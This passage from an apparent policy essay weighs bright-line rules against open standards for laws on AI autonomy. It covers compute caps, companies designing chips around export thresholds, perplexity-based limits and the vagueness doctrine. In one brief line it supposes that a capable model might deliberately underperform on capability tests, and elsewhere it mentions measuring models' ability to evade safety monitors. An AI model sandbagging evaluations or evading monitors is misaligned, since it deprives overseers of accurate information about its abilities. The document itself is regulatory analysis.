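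Combining a number with a standard works better when the number is used only to determine which developers must explain themselves. A developer whose harmless model exceeds a compute cap has broken the law, whereas under a presumption it only has to write an explanation. This advantage lasts only while there are few enough explanations for someone to check them carefully. The AI Act limits repeated requests for reassessment from providers whose models the Commission has designated. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must give objective, detailed and new reasons, and must wait at least six months after the designation decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months.

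A regulator can also ask for evidence that is hard to fake. For example, it could require the company with 400 agents to slip twenty plainly harmful proposals into the 1,200 and count how many the engineer rejects. An engineer who approves all twenty is not reviewing the proposals, even if the consultants conclude otherwise.

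## What each form costs and how people respond to it

A regulator that tests reviewers with planted proposals has to pay for every test. It can check a training run against a compute cap fairly cheaply from the company's records, but working out where to set the cap may first take a lot of research. Kaplow's 1992 article analyses this trade-off between the cost of writing a law and the cost of using it.

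### Paying once or paying every time

To write a rule listing the hazardous substances in Kaplow's example, a legislature first has to study them, but companies and courts then only need to consult the list. A standard saves the legislature this work, but every company has to study its own waste and predict what a court will think of it, and the court has to study the waste again after a release.

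Rules are therefore more worthwhile when the same kind of conduct comes up often, because lawmakers do the research once and everyone else uses it. In his later encyclopedia entry, Kaplow gives the example of dry cleaners, many of them small shops that dispose of the same fluids and few of which could work out the effects on their own. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, lawmakers might pay for research that nobody ever needs. Kaplow adds that the frequency of the conduct matters more than the number of reported court cases, since a clear rule may lead many people to comply at little expense without going to court.

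A short formula gives the break-even point. Let W be the cost of writing the law, D the cost of each decision about what it requires, and n the number of decisions that companies, regulators and courts make. The total cost of either form is W + n × D, and the two cost the same when:

n = (W for the rule − W for the standard) ÷ (D for the standard − D for the rule)

With invented figures, a rule might cost $20 million to write and $50,000 per decision, and a standard $2 million to write and $500,000 per decision. The rule costs $18 million more to write but saves $450,000 on each decision, so it is cheaper overall if there are more than 40 decisions.

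| Decisions | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $20.5 million | $7 million |
| 40 | $22 million | $22 million |
| 200 | $30 million | $102 million |

The formula assumes that both laws need the same number of decisions, but they may not. Inspectors enforcing a cap might check 200 training runs, most of them lawful, while courts applying a standard might act only after an accident. If the standard led to 20 lawsuits and no other decisions, it would cost $12 million, compared with $30 million for the rule. In practice, though, companies would also have to work out beforehand what the standard required. And Korobkin points out that rules should lead to more settlements, because the two sides are more likely to predict the same result in court.

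The effort each decision takes also depends on what the standard requires. Korobkin imagines a manufacturer that wants to put a by-product in a landfill near some houses. If the law allows whatever is reasonable given the costs and benefits, the manufacturer may have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. If the law instead allows whatever is normal in the trade, the manufacturer only has to find out what its competitors do, which may take less effort than learning a complicated rule. A duty of "meaningful oversight" would similarly be easy to understand if it meant following industry practice, but the industry would then largely set the limit on autonomy.

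Some evidence from accounting suggests that an open-textured standard does not always cost more per decision than a bright-line rule. *The Relationship between Principles-based Accounting Rules and Audit Fees* (Wan, Drum and Liu, 2022) found that auditors charge lower fees when the accounting standards a firm follows are more principles-based, that is, rely more on general aims than on detailed tests. The saving was larger for firms with stronger corporate governance. These findings are correlations, and an audit fee is only one of the costs of applying a law.

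### Adding the cost of mistakes

Kaplow thinks rules also tend to improve behaviour. When people can easily find out what the law requires, fewer of them give up harmless activities out of fear, and fewer engage in harmful ones because they expect to get away with it. A court applying a standard might consider twenty facts about how a company supervises its agents, but those facts can influence the company's behaviour only if it predicts that the court will consider them.

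However, a rule can block harmless products that a standard would allow. In the example, the rule saves $72 million at 200 decisions, but this saving disappears if the rule blocks eight such products worth $10 million each.

A single missed case can do far more damage. If a model just below the cap causes $1 billion of harm that a regulator applying the standard would have stopped, the rule costs $1.03 billion in total, while the standard still costs $102 million.

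Lawmakers have to choose before they know whether this will happen, so they need to compare each form's chance of a miss. The rule loses its advantage if its chance of missing the $1 billion case is more than 7.2 percentage points higher than the standard's, because 7.2% of $1 billion is $72 million. For a $100 billion catastrophe, a difference of 0.072 percentage points is enough. Nobody can estimate the chance of missing a dangerous AI system that precisely, so the cost of drafting and hearings should have little influence on the choice when the possible harm is this large.

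Standards can fail too, because an overworked inspector or a confused jury can miss a dangerous system. If that is more likely than a badly placed cap missing it, the rule is better by the same arithmetic.

### Training runs and deployments

Few companies train frontier models, which favours a standard for training. Scher and colleagues estimated 50 to 100 models above 10^24 operations. One decision for each would put the total not far above the break-even point in the invented example, so modest changes in the costs could reverse the result. But these companies also do many smaller runs to improve existing models. If the law covered those too, there would be many more decisions, which would favour a rule.

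The number of deployments is a stronger reason to prefer a rule. Like the dry cleaner, a dental practice that uses an agent for bookings cannot research the risks of AI autonomy and shouldn't have to. But a rule saves money only if it suits many deployments. An agent that books appointments and one that trades shares may need different limits, and lawmakers have to pay for the research behind each limit.

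The speed of change in AI favours a standard. Korobkin describes a safety device that is too expensive to be worth fitting one year and cheap enough the next. Lawmakers would have to rewrite a rule about the device, but a standard that requires cost-justified precautions would suit both years. If lawmakers had to replace the $20 million rule every year at full price and could leave the standard alone, the rule would be cheaper only if there were at least 45 decisions in each later year, instead of 40 in total.

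Kaplow replies that rules can change too, and that tax codes are both precise and often revised. He also doubts that waiting for court cases is a good way to learn, because courts often set precedents with little more information than lawmakers had at the start, and each case adds only one data point. Commissioning a study may be more efficient. A standard can adapt without an amendment, but companies then find it harder to predict. The choice between a rule and a standard depends largely on how often the rule would need a full rewrite rather than just a new figure.

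If harm could be irreversible, that is a reason to decide before anyone acts, but a licensing authority can do this under a standard too. Kaplow notes that the choice between a rule and a standard may matter less for licences and other decisions about future conduct, because an official has to decide beforehand in either case. The authority would have to pay to assess each applicant separately, which it could afford for a handful of frontier developers but not for every dental practice.

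### Too much caution or too little

Companies may respond to a vague standard by being too careful or not careful enough. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) explains how both can happen even when a company only maximises its expected profit. The company may escape liability however it behaves, which gives it less reason to take care. But if taking more care also makes it more likely to escape liability, it has an extra reason to be careful, because it may then pay for none of the harm it causes.

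In their model, a company chooses a level x of some risky activity, such as how long its agents run unsupervised. It gains B(x), others suffer expected harm L(x), and F(x) is the probability that a court will find x excessive and make the company pay for all the harm. The company therefore maximises B(x) − F(x)L(x). At the level that is best for society, a little more activity adds as much benefit as harm. The company's own gain from a little more activity at that point is:

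(1 − F)L′ − F′L

The marks (′) denote rates of change. (1 − F)L′ is the part of the extra harm that the company expects not to pay for, and F′L is the cost of being more likely to have to pay for all the harm. The company does too much of the risky activity if the result is positive and too little if it is negative.

An invented example shows the same effect with three levels of supervision. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the developer pays for the full harm if a court finds its supervision inadequate. The last two columns show the developer's expected total cost, with the chance of liability in brackets.

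| Supervision | Cost of supervision | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost if care strongly affects liability | Developer's cost if care barely affects liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 1 | 16 | 17 | 15.4 (90%) | 5.0 (25%) |
| Moderate | 4 | 10 | 14 | 9.0 (50%) | 6.0 (20%) |
| Heavy | 6 | 9 | 15 | 6.9 (10%) | 7.4 (15%) |

Moderate supervision is best for society because it has the lowest total cost. If a clear rule required it, the developer would choose it, paying 4 for supervision and nothing for harm. If care strongly affects the chance of liability, the developer chooses heavy supervision, because spending 2 more than the moderate level cuts that chance from 50% to 10%. If courts are so unpredictable, or enforcement so weak, that care barely affects the chance of liability, the developer chooses light supervision.

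Changing the penalty is a hard way to correct this. The traditional recommendation is to divide the penalty by the chance of punishment, so that offenders expect to pay for the harm they do. When care barely affects liability, moderate supervision carries a 20% chance of liability, so the developer would pay five times the harm. Moderate supervision would then cost the developer 14 and heavy supervision only 12.75, so the developer would switch from too little caution to too much. When care strongly affects liability, the penalty should be lower than the harm. A penalty of 40% of the harm makes moderate supervision the cheapest choice. Calfee and Craswell show that dividing by the chance of punishment works if offenders pay only for the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused, but courts often cannot separate that extra harm from the rest.

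A prison sentence for breaking an AI ban would probably make many developers too cautious. Calfee and Craswell find that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to be overcautious, and few people would take a small chance of life imprisonment for slightly faster research. An engineer might give up lawful work on agents. A legislature that fears a catastrophe may accept that loss. But a severe penalty will do little to encourage better supervision if developers think that prosecutors will never find out how their agents work, or that juries will decide more or less at random.

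Damages would also be a weaker deterrent than the table suggests when the harm is catastrophic, because a developer can't pay more than everything it owns.

### When only the company knows its costs

Regulators often don't know how much it would cost a company to comply. A developer may know whether it could add human reviewers cheaply or whether doing so would ruin its product, while the regulator can only guess. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, argue that a standard can help the regulator find out, because the regulator can announce a general duty, watch what companies do, and then set one requirement for all of them.

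In their numerical example, restated in millions of dollars, a precaution brings the public $5 million of benefit per company. It costs some companies $1 million and others $10 million, and nobody knows how many companies face each cost. The regulator's best guess is an even split, so it expects an average cost of $5.5 million. If it had to write a rule immediately, it would not require the precaution, and the public would gain nothing.

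Under a standard, the companies with low costs take the precaution and the others wait. The regulator then requires it of everyone if more than 55% have taken it. Otherwise it requires nothing, and the companies that acted too early can drop the precaution. Changing course in either direction costs a company $0.5 million. Even so, the standard produces an average gain of $0.76 million per company. The gain falls to $0.46 million when the regulator knows more about the companies' costs from the start, because it has less to learn.

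The standard's advantage depends on companies being able to change course cheaply. In the example, if changing course cost more than $1 million, the companies with low costs would no longer risk acting early, so the regulator would learn nothing and a rule would do at least as well. Adding reviewers to an agent might be cheap, but a developer that had spent a year building a product around unattended agents might have to redesign it.

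The method also works best with many small companies, because none of them can influence the result alone. A large company has a reason to take few precautions, because if adding more later would be expensive, the regulator may decide that a strict requirement is no longer worth the cost. Kotowski and colleagues call this a "credibility crisis" and recommend a rule in such cases, since the company cannot influence a rule that already exists. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so this is a serious objection to letting them act first. It applies less to the many businesses that use agents.

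Kotowski and colleagues assume perfect enforcement and ignore any harm that occurs while the regulator is watching. Ignoring that harm makes sense for a question such as how much capital banks should hold, if a crisis is unlikely in the meantime. But a regulator that watched developers experiment with highly autonomous systems might learn too late that the developers' precautions were inadequate.

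### Experiments on rules and standards

These models assume that people calculate their costs and chances, but people also consider what others do. *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) reports experiments on how willing people are to obey rules and standards. The two forms had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about social norms, but different effects when they did. The form of a law may therefore matter mainly in combination with what people believe about those around them.

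AI engineers usually know a good deal about how their rivals work, because they read the same papers and move between the same companies, so the results with information about norms are probably closer to their situation. An engineer who believes that every other laboratory leaves agents running overnight may easily conclude that this is compatible with "meaningful oversight". The same belief would not change the meaning of a 12-hour limit, though the engineer might still break the limit because everyone else did.

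Accounting experiments more closely resemble the choices a company executive makes. Accountants use the word "standards" for both precise and imprecise requirements. The American standard on leases, for example, long treated a lease much like a purchase, and required the company to record a debt on its balance sheet, if the lease covered at least 75% of the asset's useful life. The international standard's test was whether the lease covered "the major part" of that life. Under the American test, a company could sign a lease for 74% and keep the debt off its balance sheet if the lease passed the other tests.

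*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) describes two experiments in which chief financial officers made reporting decisions under more and less precise standards. Under the less precise standard, the officers agreed with each other more and were less likely to report aggressively, which roughly means stretching the requirements to make a company look better. This is surprising because critics of open wording expect people to interpret it in different ways and to their own advantage.

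The experiments also varied the strength of the audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts. A strong committee made aggressive reporting less likely under the more precise standard but had no effect under the less precise one. This may be because executives can more easily follow the letter of a numerical requirement while ignoring its purpose, which gives a committee more to prevent. If AI companies behave the same way, a compute cap would need strong internal safety committees alongside it.

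The temptation to stay just inside a numerical limit probably carries over to AI. A developer with a cap of 10^23 operations has much the same reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^22 as a finance officer has to sign a lease for 74%. The agreement among the officers is less likely to carry over, because it draws on shared professional training and regular challenges from auditors, which give them a good idea of what a fair account looks like. AI developers have no comparable tradition of deciding whether one person can meaningfully supervise fifty agents. They also have more at stake than participants in an experiment, because under a strict reading of "meaningful" they could lose months of work while a competitor carried on.

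## Whether a number keeps its meaning as AI changes and developers adapt

A developer that stops a training run just below a legal cap is gaming the number if the system is still about as dangerous. A number can also become obsolete without gaming if, as AI changes, dangerous systems fall below a cap that once excluded them. Lawmakers can fix an obsolete number by changing it. If developers are gaming the number, they will adapt to the new one too, and lawmakers may have to measure something else.

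### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from each training operation. As it improves, developers can build an equally capable model with less compute, so a fixed compute cap permits more capable models every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates such as the threefold figure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Long-term comparison is difficult because new models soon get nearly full marks on most AI tests, so the researchers built a single statistical scale to compare models that never took the same test.

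With sixfold gains each year, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take a sixth of that in a year and a thirty-sixth in two years. MIRI's cap of 10^24 would therefore have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^22 within two years to keep the same limit on capability. The last row of the table uses an invented rate to show the effect of much slower progress.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap needed after one year | Cap needed after two years | Time until the cap must fall to 10^22 |
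| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 1.5 times | 6.7 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 11 years |

If the cap stayed at 10^24 operations, a run of that size in two years would match one of 3.6 × 10^25 today, about nine times the compute behind DeepSeek-R1. Secret training would also get easier, because a run of 2.8 × 10^22 operations would then match one of 10^24 today. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100 chips would need about 20 days for the smaller run, compared with 730 days for the larger one.

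Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP training run costs about a million dollars, so after two years of both trends, training an equally capable model would cost about $16,000. To catch such a run, inspectors would have to monitor a growing number of computers, or a large share of them from the start.

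These calculations may overstate the problem for smaller training runs. Many new techniques help large runs more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. If the sixfold estimate mostly reflects the largest models, the gain at the scale of MIRI's cap might be closer to threefold.

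MIRI mainly replies that its draft treaty would slow these gains by restricting research as well as training. It suggests a "whitelist" for the runs that inspectors monitor. Developers could use any algorithm that existed before the agreement, and inspectors would flag anything newer. The parties could also change the thresholds.

The whitelist would help with declared runs but not with runs that inspectors never found. Inspectors would also have to decide when a modified version of an old algorithm counts as new. MIRI expects the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and efficiency would keep improving in the meantime. MIRI acknowledges that research limits would be harder to verify once many people had AI systems that could do the research themselves, and its draft lets people keep the models they already have.

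### The 10^26 threshold in existing laws

California's threshold already seems to miss some of the models it was meant for. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and says that outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figure includes post-training, which SB 53 also counts.

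SB 53 therefore probably doesn't treat most of these models as "frontier models". Anthropic may still be covered, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. But SB 53's duties for each new frontier model would not apply to the smaller ones. If a smaller model ran unsupervised and emptied thousands of bank accounts, the theft would presumably fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only frontier models. The federal testing programme in S. 2938 has the same threshold, so it would not have to examine that model either.

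The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, when no publicly known model had reached it. If efficiency had improved sixfold a year since then, a developer could have matched a 10^26 model of 2023 with about 4.6 × 10^23 training operations by October 2026. With threefold yearly gains, it would have needed about 3.7 × 10^24. On either estimate, laws that use the figure cover a much smaller share of capable models than it would have covered in 2023.

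Legislators could lower the threshold to 10^25, the figure in the EU's AI Act and in the Sanders and Casar pause. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a proposed safety threshold at that level is about 100 times below the compute of leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's disclosure weakens the comparison, since a frontier model that used less than 10^26 operations exceeds the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. Sacks's worry about smaller developers is harder to dismiss, because more of them will be able to afford 10^25 operations as computing gets cheaper.

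### Chips built to fit a rule

Companies can game a numerical threshold much faster than technical progress makes it obsolete. On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued a rule on selling advanced chips to China. Exporters needed a licence for a chip that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and score at least 4,800 for processing performance. The score multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so the speed of that exchange was a proxy for how useful a chip would be in a large cluster.

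Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with an interconnect of exactly 600 gigabytes a second and a score of 4,992. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but an interconnect of 400 gigabytes a second. The company told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test". In 2023 it did the same with its newer H100, creating the H800.

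| Chip | Performance score | Interconnect (gigabytes a second) | Licence under the October 2022 rule | Licence under the October 2023 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H800 scored more than three times the performance limit and was still legal to sell, because the rule covered only chips that met both of its conditions. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, the basis of DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers wrote software that did calculations while data was moving between chips, which made up for much of the speed lost to the slower interconnect.

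The Bureau rewrote the rule on 17 October 2023, about a year after the first version. The new rule dropped the interconnect test and required a licence for data-centre chips that scored 4,800 or more. It also covered chips scoring at least 1,600 if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was 5.92 or more. The density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that it applied to the company's chips immediately.

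A second band in the 2023 rule started at a score of 2,400 for chips above a fairly low density. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. It kept the full 900-gigabyte interconnect, which no longer counted, and it could read its own memory faster than the H100, which helps it run a trained model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect speed, so interconnect speed was a test again. That summer the government let sales resume.

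Nvidia broke no rule, and it could work out what it was allowed to sell, which is the benefit Scalia wanted from clear rules. Designing a product to meet a number is harmless if meeting the number also removes the danger, as when a driver slows from 70 miles an hour to 54. The A800 and H800 were a problem because Nvidia could cut their interconnect speed and keep most of what Chinese developers wanted.

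A numerical limit on AI autonomy would encourage developers to design around it. If a law banned agents that run for more than 24 hours and take more than 1,000 actions without approval, a company could sell one that ran for a week but stopped at 999 actions. If the law counted only actions, the agent could write one long script and run it as a single action. Developers can also get round open-textured standards, for example through nominal approval, but they cannot be sure a court will accept the result.

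### A limit on perplexity

The leading AI companies have started to argue about a different number, perplexity. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed such limits in November 2026, with perplexity as the shared measure. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They would loosen the limits as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI calling perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

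Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a model predicts four words in turn and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

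A limit on a model's loss has an advantage over a compute cap because it accounts for better algorithms. A developer who needed only a sixth of the compute to get the same results would still reach the limit at the same loss.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to write code and solve problems. His figures, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare pretraining loss with scores on a capability index that Anthropic calculates from many tests.

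| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Scores on the index also rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses. The comparison is weaker because the index is Anthropic's own and because, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes, the evaluation settings varied between models. But the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 at almost the same loss is hard to explain by settings alone.

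Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game, because a developer can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. A company that wanted to stay within the limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text. It could, for example, leave the kind of writing used in the test out of pretraining and teach the model that material later. Companies also measure loss with their own code and data, so their figures can't be compared directly, and a limit for all of them would first require a common test.

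Third, Kaplan expects a limit on loss to push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. This may be the most serious objection for a law on autonomy, because reinforcement learning is the stage that teaches a model to carry out long tasks. The limit would therefore encourage developers to do more of the training that makes agents autonomous.

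Falling loss can also overstate gains in capability. Radar Digital reports a METR estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured gains in its models' capabilities have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why. A limit based on the earlier relationship between loss and capability could have stopped OpenAI sooner than the drafters intended.

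Kaplan's criticism is strongest against a limit that uses loss alone, and Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". If he is right, a very low loss is a good reason to investigate a model, but a higher loss does not show that the model is safe, so loss would suit a rebuttable presumption better than a safe harbour.

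OpenAI's proposal also leaves a lot to judgement. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is an open-textured standard. They did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

### Judging when a company has crossed a threshold

Even a threshold that sounds measurable can be hard to apply. Suppose a law required a company to stop using AI agents in its research once they had doubled the speed of its progress. Someone would have to choose which tasks to measure and which earlier period to compare against, and then decide how much of any increase the agents had caused.

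In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to internal data and thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI helping with the research. It also says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

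The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that increase, because the agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's increase came in late 2025 and was about the same size, so it may have had the same cause. Both accounts accept that Anthropic sped up, but under the hypothetical law the company would have to stop using agents if METR's account is right and could keep using them if nostalgebraist's is.

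Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where the redactions mattered. A court could order a company to produce the evidence in private, but rival developers would not learn from the ruling exactly what had counted.

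Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Including expected progress lets the company start precautions before the danger arrives, but an inspector can't check a forecast the way they can recount a training run's operations. If the threshold were in a criminal statute, a company that wanted to carry on could forecast slower progress, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it was lying.

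### Keeping a number up to date

The simplest way to keep a compute cap from becoming obsolete is to revise it on a schedule. A statute could lower the cap automatically, and a 36% cut every three months would keep pace with sixfold yearly gains. After two years, though, the cap would be four times too low if the real yearly gain were threefold, and almost three times too high if it were tenfold. A falling cap also makes it harder to plan, since a run legal in January might be illegal by June. And the cap cannot keep falling for long. At sixfold gains it would reach 10^22 in under three years, and MIRI chose that figure for its monitoring threshold so that hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident.

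California leaves more room for judgement. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to change the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. Officials can take Kaplan's disclosure into account, which no formula could do, but their recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape the law for years.

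A regulator that can change the number without new legislation would usually be faster, though perhaps not fast enough. If an American agency took 18 months to revise a cap while developers' efficiency grew sixfold each year, they would be almost 15 times as efficient by the time the new cap applied. The chip rules show that political will matters as much as legal power. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI work in China, she would control it "the very next day". But the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025. Her warning also made the line less bright, because a company could no longer rely on the line even if it complied exactly.

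Using several measures together makes gaming harder. A developer can raise its model's loss by changing the training data, but it would find it harder to also lower the model's scores on capability tests without making the product worse. Kaplan suggests measuring the model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead suggests measuring how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The oversight measure is the closest of these to autonomy.

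The rule must also specify how to combine the test results. If a ban applies only to systems that fail every test, a developer needs to game only one, as Nvidia did with interconnect speed. A capable model might also deliberately do badly on a test. Companies would run most of these measurements themselves, so both Kaplan and Anthropic want independent evaluators inside the companies to check the results. The evaluators would need a legal right to report their findings, because otherwise a company could redact the most important evidence.

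Lawmakers could also limit what companies do with a model, regardless of its scores. Faisal describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies should wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it in their own AI research. Better algorithms would not change the length of the wait, and an inspector could check it against the company's records. But the company would first have to decide whether its new model advanced the frontier. A time limit on unsupervised agents would avoid that difficulty, though it would still go out of date as agents got faster. Under a 24-hour limit, an agent that takes 40 actions an hour can take 960 without approval, and a later version that works ten times as fast can take 9,600.

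## Whether an open standard gives fair notice of a crime

A 24-hour limit may go out of date, but a developer can tell whether an agent has exceeded it. Someone accused of running an agent without "meaningful" oversight could argue that nobody knows what counts as meaningful until a jury decides. In the United States, this argument can defeat the law, because under the vagueness doctrine courts refuse to enforce a law that gives people no fair notice of what it forbids or that invites arbitrary enforcement. English judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they have other ways to protect a defendant from an uncertain offence.

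### Notice for citizens and limits on officials

The US Supreme Court explained both parts of the doctrine in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). People need a reasonable chance to know what the law prohibits, and officials need explicit standards so that the legislature does not leave basic policy to "policemen, judges, and juries". The city had prosecuted Richard Grayned under an ordinance against noise that disturbs classes, after he joined a demonstration outside a high school. The Court upheld the ordinance despite its imprecise wording because the justices thought people could judge a disturbance by its effect on the school's normal work. A law on AI could similarly tie "meaningful" oversight to an observable effect, such as whether the supervisor could have stopped the agent in time.

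In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a California statute that required people who wandered the streets to give police "credible and reliable" identification on request. Officers had detained or arrested Edward Lawson about fifteen times in less than two years. The Court objected that the statute let each officer decide what was credible. It said that the vagueness doctrine's requirement of guidelines for law enforcement was more important than its requirement of notice. A ban on AI autonomy would have a similar defect if each inspector could decide, without guidance, which companies' oversight was meaningful.

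Courts do not demand the same precision from every law. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged an ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The shop lost, and the Supreme Court listed four considerations that affect how much vagueness the Constitution allows:

- Penalty: courts tolerate more vagueness in a civil law than in a criminal one, because a mistake costs the defendant less.
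- Economic regulation: the test is looser for rules on business, since companies can read the law before they act and can often ask a regulator what it means.
- Scienter: a requirement that the offender acted with knowledge or intent can make up for some vagueness, especially by protecting people who had no warning.
- Speech: the test is stricter if the law might deter people from exercising a constitutional right such as free speech. The Court considered this the most important factor.

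California's SB 53 does well on the first two, because it regulates companies and carries civil penalties. The Sanders and Casar ban would also regulate companies, but courts would examine it more strictly because individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The effect on speech is harder to predict. AI companies already argue in court that rules about their models regulate speech, and if judges accept that argument for a ban on development, its drafters will have to be more precise.

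### Montana's missing speed limit

Montana once limited the daytime speed of cars by a standard instead of a number. According to KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, the state had a "reasonable and prudent" speed law from 1955 until the national limit of 55 miles per hour took effect in 1974, and it returned to that standard in 1995. Heavy trucks and night driving had numerical limits.

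On 10 March 1996, Rudy Stanko overtook a highway patrolman, Kenneth Breidenbach, on a rural road. Breidenbach followed him for eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour before pulling him over. It was daylight, the road was dry and there was hardly any traffic. Stanko was driving a nearly new sports car in excellent condition, and he testified that he had been extra careful because he knew an officer was behind him. But the road was narrow and had no shoulders, with hills, curves and occasional bumps from frost. Breidenbach thought 85 was unreasonable there. He gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable, but two juries convicted Stanko.

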